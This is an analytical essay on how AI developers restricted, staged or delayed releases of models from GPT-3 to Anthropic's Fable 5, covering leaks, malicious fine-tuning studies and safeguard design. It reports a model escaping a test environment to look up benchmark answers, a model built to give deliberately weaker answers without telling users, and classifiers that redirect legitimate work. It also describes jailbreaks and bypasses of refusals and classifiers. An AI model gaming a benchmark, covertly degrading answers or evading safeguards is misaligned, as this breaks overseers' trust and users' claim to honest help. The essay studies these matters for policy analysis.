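OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic launched Claude. Between those dates, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to get the model to behave harmfully. Testers asked, for example, how to make a dangerous chemical from basic ingredients and kitchen supplies, and OpenAI fixed such problems before the launch, according to Fortune (2023). By OpenAI's measurements, the finished model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content.

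OpenAI's delay of GPT-4 is the clearest case in the period of a developer using a delay to find and reduce specific problems. The company had also asked forecasters how to keep the launch from speeding up competition between developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would help. OpenAI published that advice in the system card but launched without the extra delay. Altman warned at the time that other developers would not put the same safety limits on their models, and that society had limited time to work out how to respond.

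Some people were already using GPT-4 by then, because Microsoft had built an early version into its Bing search engine in February. Within days, users were publishing long conversations in which the chatbot produced threats and declarations of love, and Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five exchanges. OpenAI held back GPT-4's ability to analyze images after the launch. It first gave this ability to Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, and opened it to paying customers in September 2023, after training the model to refuse to identify people from their faces.

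### DALL-E 2, Imagen, Parti and a rival anyone could download

Image generators went through the same process more quickly. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The company said it was worried about sexual and violent images, faked pictures of real people, and bias. For example, the early model mostly produced white men when asked for a lawyer. OpenAI filtered the training data, blocked certain prompts, and at first told users not to share realistic faces.

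OpenAI then widened access in planned steps. According to its published timeline (OpenAI, 2022), it began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in April, and admitted 1,000 people a week from May. In July it started charging and invited a million more. It ended the waiting list on 28 September, when the service had over 1.5 million users (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). OpenAI attributed this last step to stronger filters and what it had learned from real use.

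Google was stricter, announcing Imagen in May 2022 without releasing the code or a demo. Its researchers explained that they had trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a set of images and captions scraped from the web that included pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They also found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. A month later another Google team presented Parti, which had 20 billion parameters, and declined to release the model, code or data "without further safeguards in place".

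On 22 August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a similarly ambitious image generator, after they had already leaked. The model ran on a good home graphics card, and users could switch off its safety filter by changing a few lines of code. Emad Mostaque, who ran the company, argued that ordinary people deserved more trust than a central, unelected body controlling the technology.

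OpenAI sent out a million invitations to DALL-E 2 in July 2022, before Stable Diffusion's weights were public. It dropped the waiting list 37 days after the weights were released, but kept its prompt filters. Stable Diffusion's release may have determined which week OpenAI dropped the list, but OpenAI was already moving quickly toward open access.

Google never released Parti, and from late 2022 it showed Imagen only in limited demos. It gave the general public a successor, Imagen 2, through Bard in February 2024. That was seventeen months after Stable Diffusion came out, too long for a rival's release to be the immediate cause. Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the service from generating people, because an attempt to correct the kind of bias Google had found in 2022 had produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Google began to restore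 the feature, with a newer model, in late August.

The open release did lead to some of the harm that Google and OpenAI had worried about. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse material, reported that more than 20,000 AI-generated images had been posted in one month on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. Offenders favoured Stable Diffusion. The problem with scraped data was also, if anything, worse than Google had said. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported over 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse in LAION-5B, the larger collection from which Stability AI had drawn its training data.

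### Voice cloning

Developers of voice models warned mainly about impersonation. Microsoft's VALL-E, described in January 2023, could read any text in a person's voice, given three seconds of their recorded speech. Its developers warned that people might use it to fool voice identification or impersonate someone, and Microsoft did not release it. Meta's Voicebox, announced that June, needed only two seconds of speech. Meta published a paper and audio samples but withheld the model and code because of "the potential risks of misuse". It also built a classifier to distinguish the model's speech from real recordings.

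OpenAI developed its own system, Voice Engine, in late 2022, and disclosed in March 2024 that it could clone a voice from a 15-second sample. OpenAI gave the system to a handful of partners, including a health system that used an old recording to restore the voice of a patient with a brain tumour. The partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and OpenAI put a watermark in the audio. OpenAI also advised banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities.

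By then people could already buy voice cloning elsewhere. The start-up ElevenLabs had opened a cloning service in January 2023, the same month as the VALL-E paper, and within days users were cloning celebrities' voices to read out hateful texts. Fortune reported that by March phone scammers were imitating people's relatives and pretending to need money urgently. In January 2024 a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs' software, in calls telling thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The US communications regulator fined the consultant $6 million.

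People no longer need VALL-E to clone a voice. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. In January 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-TTS, which copies a voice from three seconds of audio, the same amount VALL-E needed three years earlier.

Microsoft never released VALL-E to the public, and Meta never released Voicebox. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had no plans to put VALL-E 2 into a product, though it sold approved customers a separate cloning service that required recorded consent. Meta put up a web demo of Voicebox's successor, Audiobox, with watermarked audio. A year after previewing Voice Engine, OpenAI had still not launched its voice cloning to the public, and it later offered custom voices only to selected business customers.

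There is little good data on the harm done by cloned voices. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, but the Federal Trade Commission, which collects the reports, does not record how many callers used a cloned voice. In experiments by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), listeners took a clone and a real recording for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised cloned speech as artificial only about 60% of the time. So the developers were right about what the technology could do. Withholding their three models kept those models from criminals, but voice cloning was still widely available.

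### Did rivals end the restrictions?

The dates for some models, but not others, support the common view that developers in these years held models back until a competitor released something similar, whatever their safety tests had found.

| Model | Start of restriction | Wider access | Interval | Comparable system already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | November 2021 | 17 months | AI21's model, August 2021 |
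| LaMDA | May 2021 | March 2023, as Bard, with a waiting list | 22 months | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | About a year | ChatGPT |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | Under 6 months | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | February 2024, as Imagen 2 | 20 months | Stable Diffusion |
| Parti | June 2022 | None | – | Stable Diffusion |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months | None as capable |
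| VALL-E | January 2023 | None | – | ElevenLabs, January 2023 |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | None | – | ElevenLabs |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | Selected partners | – | ElevenLabs |

LaMDA is the strongest evidence that competition decided when companies released the models they had held back. After ChatGPT became a threat, Google released Bard, which ran on LaMDA and had the same fault Google had given as its reason for waiting. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the resulting competition a "race to the bottom". Claude also fits, by Anthropic's own account, but unlike in Google's case, ChatGPT's launch removed the danger the company had cited.

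GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 fit only partly. Rivals had arrived, but OpenAI had also built filters, gathered months of evidence from users, and kept the ability to cut off their access. Outsiders could see that these safeguards existed but had little way to check whether they were good enough to justify wider access. GPT-4 does not fit, because no public rival matched it, although fear of competitors may well have discouraged OpenAI from waiting longer.

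The voice models are the clearest exceptions, because all three were still withheld at the end of 2024 despite rivals' products. Their developers probably lost little by withholding them. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, whereas neither Microsoft nor Meta depended on selling cloned voices, and a scandal over a faked voice could have cost either company more than the product would earn. OpenAI could still earn revenue from Voice Engine because it used the model for ChatGPT's preset voices, without offering cloning.

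## Open-weight models: limited access, delay and filtered training

Most of the models that developers held back between 2020 and 2024 ran on the developers' own servers, so they could narrow access again if something went wrong after launch, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot and Google did with AI-generated pictures of people. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option.

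A developer that releases a hosted model in stages can learn from each stage and stop the release or withdraw access, but it cannot take back weights it has published. OpenAI could still stage the release of GPT-2's weights because it had trained the model in four sizes and could learn from the small ones before publishing the large ones.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this training stays in the weights when they are released. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. Sometimes this isn't even necessary. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

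A cautious developer therefore has to take most of its precautions before publication. Meta tried to limit who received the weights of LLaMA, OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models to run more tests, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI changed what Kimi K3.1 Pro learned.

### LLaMA leaks within a week

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four text models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that few researchers could study large models fully, and that this was holding back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. It offered the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, but only case by case and under a noncommercial licence. Meta said the limits were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

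A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, disagreed, saying the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who looked for it.

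In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta on behalf of the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They called the leak predictable and said that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They gave the example of asking for a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and requests money. ChatGPT refused to write it, but LLaMA complied. The actual cases they cited were milder. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford University had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA, because it gave false and troubling answers. Meta's restriction had failed, but three months after the leak there was still little evidence that the model was very dangerous.

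Giving weights to many people is risky even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten recipients and about 63% with a thousand. Meta wanted many researchers to study LLaMA, and each one who received the weights made a leak more likely. Sharing weights with a handful of partners under signed agreements, like those who studied the larger GPT-2 models, is much safer.

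The senators asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API or a limited environment on its own servers. This would have kept the weights in Meta's hands but prevented some research that requires direct access to them. In July 2023, Meta instead published a successor, Llama 2, that businesses could download and use. The senators had noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success, and if he was right, the leak caused Meta some embarrassment but did little harm to its business.

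### OpenAI postpones its open model twice

OpenAI promised to release an open-weight model in June 2025, which would be its first language model with published weights since GPT-2. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reported that Altman postponed it that month because of "something unexpected and quite amazing". This first delay had no stated connection to safety.

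On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman announced a second delay. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and did not know how long these would take. Samaa TV quoted his explanation that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. Aidan Clark, who worked on the model at OpenAI, called it phenomenal but also said its release could not be undone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI published the model 25 days later, on 5 August, in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

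OpenAI released gpt-oss alongside an unusually direct attempt to measure what someone misusing it could do. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers objected that such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker will alter. They instead tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could and then measured the result, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

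The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises, with access to a command line.

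The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with both open and closed models. Three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, represented what anyone could already download. OpenAI's closed model o3 served as a rough ceiling. The company had judged o3 to be below the High level in its Preparedness Framework, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would presumably be below High as well.

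In biology, malicious fine-tuning made a large difference. One test required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one beat the human experts' score of about 20%. A test of the released version alone would have missed this ability. But the fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

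The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often only slightly. For example, it matched Kimi K2 on practical know-how and was slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in procedures. Its clearest lead was on a new set of troubleshooting questions, which experts had written from procedures that are not online. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests, in which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek.

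The hacking results were less worrying. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. Its score on held-out professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. No model succeeded without hints in five simulated networks that required a sequence of steps. Most failures had little to do with hacking and came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker might manage that many on a private copy of the software, but could hardly do so on a live system without being noticed.

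Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would increase the biological capabilities already available at most slightly, and that the added risk was small. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models in the same way, so they understated what those models could do and probably overstated what gpt-oss would add. In other respects, their estimate may have been too low, because they used small training sets and simple tools and did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers also have years to find better methods, since the weights will remain available. However, anyone with enough computing power can download gpt-oss and repeat the exercise, which outsiders cannot do with a model that stays on its developer's servers.

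The researchers also acknowledged that many small increases can add up to a dangerous one, a weakness that OpenAI's 2019 comparison of GPT-2 sizes shared. They expected that even small open models might one day reach the High level, and said developers would then need new methods to keep releasing weights safely.

### Did Chinese models cause the delay?

Another explanation for the second delay is that OpenAI did not want to look weak beside its Chinese competitors. Moonshot launched Kimi K2 on the day of Altman's announcement, and other strong open models from China followed. At the end of July, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, listed them and wondered whether OpenAI was partly waiting until its model was "notably better" than they were.

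Most of the evidence for the rumour about Kimi is the suggestive timing, though OpenAI had also shown in June that it would postpone the model for other reasons. Gizmodo (2025) quoted a post by Yuchen Jin, who had heard that the rumour was wrong. According to Jin, OpenAI's model was much smaller than Kimi K2, and the company had found "a big issue just before release". Jin would not say what the issue was, so this account is no easier to check than the rumour.

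The safety study gives some evidence for each side. SecureBio's tests were finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so at least that part of the work did not need the second delay. But OpenAI's own biology tests included both models, so its researchers were still running safety comparisons after 11 July, and the delay was not an empty pretext. It is harder to say whether those comparisons were the reason for the delay or were just done during it.

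Competition could also have affected the safety case. OpenAI gave extra weight to what gpt-oss would add beyond existing open models, so every strong Chinese release made gpt-oss look less dangerous. A company could wait for such releases in good faith and still benefit from them commercially.

Safety testing was probably a real reason for the second delay, and competition may have been another. OpenAI mostly gained a better estimate of the risk from the 25 days. The study gave it grounds to go ahead, and Wallace and colleagues reported no dangerous ability that the company had to remove before release.

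### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and made it available immediately in its apps and API. It published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November, and until then could still have decided to withhold them. The company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not advance what freely available models could do.

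It had reasons to be careful. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British institute and its American counterpart, had examined the previous model, Kimi K3, in July, shortly before its weights were due to be released. K3 was well behind the best closed models. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, it never gained full control, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. But K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop the attempts.

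Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gave Moonshot's scores on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model still succeeded more than twice as often as K3, presumably because getting better at programming in general also makes a model better at breaking programs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so the removal probably affected only the new training and left K3's existing hacking knowledge in place.

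Moonshot achieved its modest stated aim, according to its own figures. K3.1 Pro was slightly behind DeepSeek's open model with the removal and would have been ahead without it. But Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check these figures when Moonshot published them. Maier wrote that the term "open-weight" described only an intention until the weights came out.

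After the release, outside testing suggested that the model was stronger than Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek had indicated. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. According to AISI, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. By this measure, it did extend what freely available models can do, even without the hacking material.

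Removing material from the training data has one advantage over refusals and filters. A user can train a model to stop refusing, but teaching it something it never learned takes data, skill and computing power. OpenAI's experience suggests that the removal must be thorough to have much effect. It roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues saw a possible upside, since an attacker who added the missing biology back might not gain much either.

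The 90.5% that Moonshot measured without the removal is the better estimate of Kimi's worst case, since someone with similar training material could try to bring the released model back up to that level. Moonshot's comparison measures only the effect of removing that material. Someone maliciously fine-tuning the released weights would try to make the model as dangerous as possible, and the result might be worse than either version Moonshot tested.

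Removal is therefore a poor substitute for withholding if the remaining ability is dangerous. It makes more sense for a developer that has already decided to publish and wants to avoid adding the last increment of ability. Moonshot also stood to gain politically from looking responsible. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 had drawn scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Still, a company that only wanted to reassure people would probably not have published a score showing that its new model was much better at hacking than the old one.

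### How long until an open model catches up

By late 2026, open-weight models usually caught up with the best closed ones within months, which limits the delay any restriction can achieve.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay on a general index of model ability. For each open model, Raschka counted the days between it and the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. It was still the best open model on 3 December, but the gap had grown to 93 days only because time had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Part of the American gap is a matter of choice. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that OpenAI and Google publish some models but keep their most capable ones on controlled services.

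Other measures give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to what users would notice, and a single general number can understate the gap.

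For cyberattacks, AISI estimated in July that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In December it judged that the gap had "broadly held". The July range came from two results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which matched closed models from four months earlier on short exercises but only one from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI trusted the smaller gap more because it had more short exercises than simulated networks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they were.

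The open models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it did not get as far. An attacker may not need the best model if a cheaper one allows many more attempts for the same money.

AISI regards the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. On that view, withholding a model does little for these defenders unless the developer also gives them access to it. They had four to five months between the release of Mythos 5 in June and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company keeps such a model entirely to itself for its first few months, competitors can catch up in that time, but outside defenders cannot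 use the model to find and patch flaws.

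## Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give outside defenders a head start by sharing Claude Mythos Preview with only about 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain important software. The public had learned of the model twelve days before the announcement because of a mistake.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable online store. The company's blog software made uploads public by default, and Anthropic blamed "human error". In a draft announcement among the files, Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.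 It planned to let organisations use Mythos to strengthen their own code first.

Anthropic had therefore planned a restricted release before any press coverage of Mythos. But in the draft it also gave the more ordinary reason that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. In the model's system card, published in April, Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's hacking skills, which does not rule out cost as another factor.

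### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". It named eleven launch organisations besides itself: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

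Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security work, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. After an initial period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) At those prices, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Anthropic set the prices itself and the credits cost it only the computing they used, so their face value probably overstates what it gave up.

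Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed this ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. A model that can work out how to change a large program can also find flaws in it. Many flaws go unnoticed for years because few people have the expertise to find them, and a capable model makes that expertise much easier to get. Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have models as good, and that some people who got hold of them would be less careful. But the same skill helps people find flaws in order to fix them, so Anthropic concluded that those who maintain important software should have the model first.

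Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published about seven months after Anthropic's announcement, bore out both the claim about coding skill and the prediction about other developers. It was good at hacking even without the hacking material, and it matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in some outside tests.

It is less clear how much a head start of this length can achieve. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. Defenders could use the head start to fix some of the most widely used programs, but not everything attackers might target. Giving the model to more defenders would make the head start more useful, but each new user also gives attackers another way to reach it.

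Anthropic gave three main examples of what the model had found:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over a network.
- In FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.
- In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

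The maintainers had patched all of these by the time of the announcement. Anthropic also wrote that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could not describe the unpatched ones without helping attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. Once the maintainers fix a flaw and Anthropic releases the details, outsiders can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same details in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

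### No rule required the restriction

In a footnote to the Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", which do not cover cyberattacks. It judged that the catastrophic risks the policy does cover remained low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would be low even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty. It also concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

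Anthropic held the model back when its policy did not require it to, which counts somewhat in its favour. But this also meant that the company had no published test for ending the restriction. It said only that it needed safeguards able to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. Anthropic did not say how well they had to perform, so it would judge for itself when they were good enough.

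The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks if it released a model significantly more capable than those it had already assessed. Anthropic did so in the system card on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was too late, because the launch partners already had the model. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, which supports the factual part of the objection, but whether such a trial counts as a release is a matter of interpretation. Anthropic's staff had used an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's internal systems.

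### Unauthorised users on the first day

Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the restriction. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg found that they were a handful of people in a private Discord chat, who got in partly because one of them was an outside contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they guessed the model's web address and got in through a contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems.

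The group could use the model but did not, as far as anyone has reported, obtain its weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut off its access, which Meta could not do after LLaMA leaked. But the plan depended on keeping the model from attackers for some months, and this small chat group gained access within a day. Professional criminals or a hostile government would presumably try harder to gain access.

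### The White House and the list of partners

The US government soon had a say in who could use Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. By mid-April, the White House was discussing with Anthropic how federal agencies could use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

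Later that month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the administration, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. The National Security Agency already used the model, so the officials may have worried about the government's own access. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson responded that "Compute is not a constraint".

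Anthropic eventually added more organisations than it had first proposed. On 2 June, it announced about 150 new ones in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the government, its partners and others. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

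### One model released as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the users who already had Mythos Preview. The two are the same new model, but Fable has extra safeguards, some of which Anthropic lifts for Mythos. For either one, Anthropic charged $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens, which was 60% below what it had charged for Mythos Preview. The public got a model of this class 105 days after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally in February. That interval is closer than the 63 days to the four months that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back.

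Anthropic explained in its launch post that Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that check users' requests. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. When they detect one, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. Someone whose harmless question is flagged still gets a useful answer, and an attacker should get no more help than Opus 4.8 would give.

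Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, and modestly better than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, so the public's access to hacking help stayed about where it had been. In June, Anthropic released the new model's other abilities, such as programming and office work, but continued to restrict the hacking ability that had worried it most in April.

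The arrangement works only if attackers cannot get around the classifiers. Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for breaking them, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a short test. Anthropic wrote that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

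New safeguards that outsiders had tested were roughly what Anthropic had said in April it was waiting for. It is harder to tell how much the cost of running the model also mattered. By June Anthropic had a much cheaper model, but it still feared that demand would exceed its capacity. It included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra to use it. A shortage of computing power may therefore have contributed to the wait, as the leaked draft suggested.

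### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would reach only this harmless material. It used a larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch and acknowledged that the safeguards could also redirect legitimate scientific and security work.

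Anthropic reported that classifiers sent requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this average doesn't show how often it happened to the people most affected. A security analyst could trigger a classifier many times a day, while someone who uses Fable to write contracts may never trigger one. Anthropic also chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, dangerous or not, until it could make those classifiers more precise. A researcher developing gene therapies would therefore mostly have been using Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised some biomedical researchers a separate programme without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

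Anthropic also required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests that might each look harmless. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Even so, it said the rule carried "real costs for us with customers".

Anthropic also restricted help with building frontier language models, because it did not want to speed up competitors who might be less careful. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 was at first designed to give users who asked for this help deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within 48 hours, it changed the safeguard so that these requests visibly went to an Opus model as well. Besides any safety benefit, the restriction still protects Anthropic's commercial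 position, but customers can now see when it applies to them.

### The government shuts both models down

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

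The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing launch partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the researchers had reached only the harmless material in the safety margin, and their method gave an attacker nothing new.

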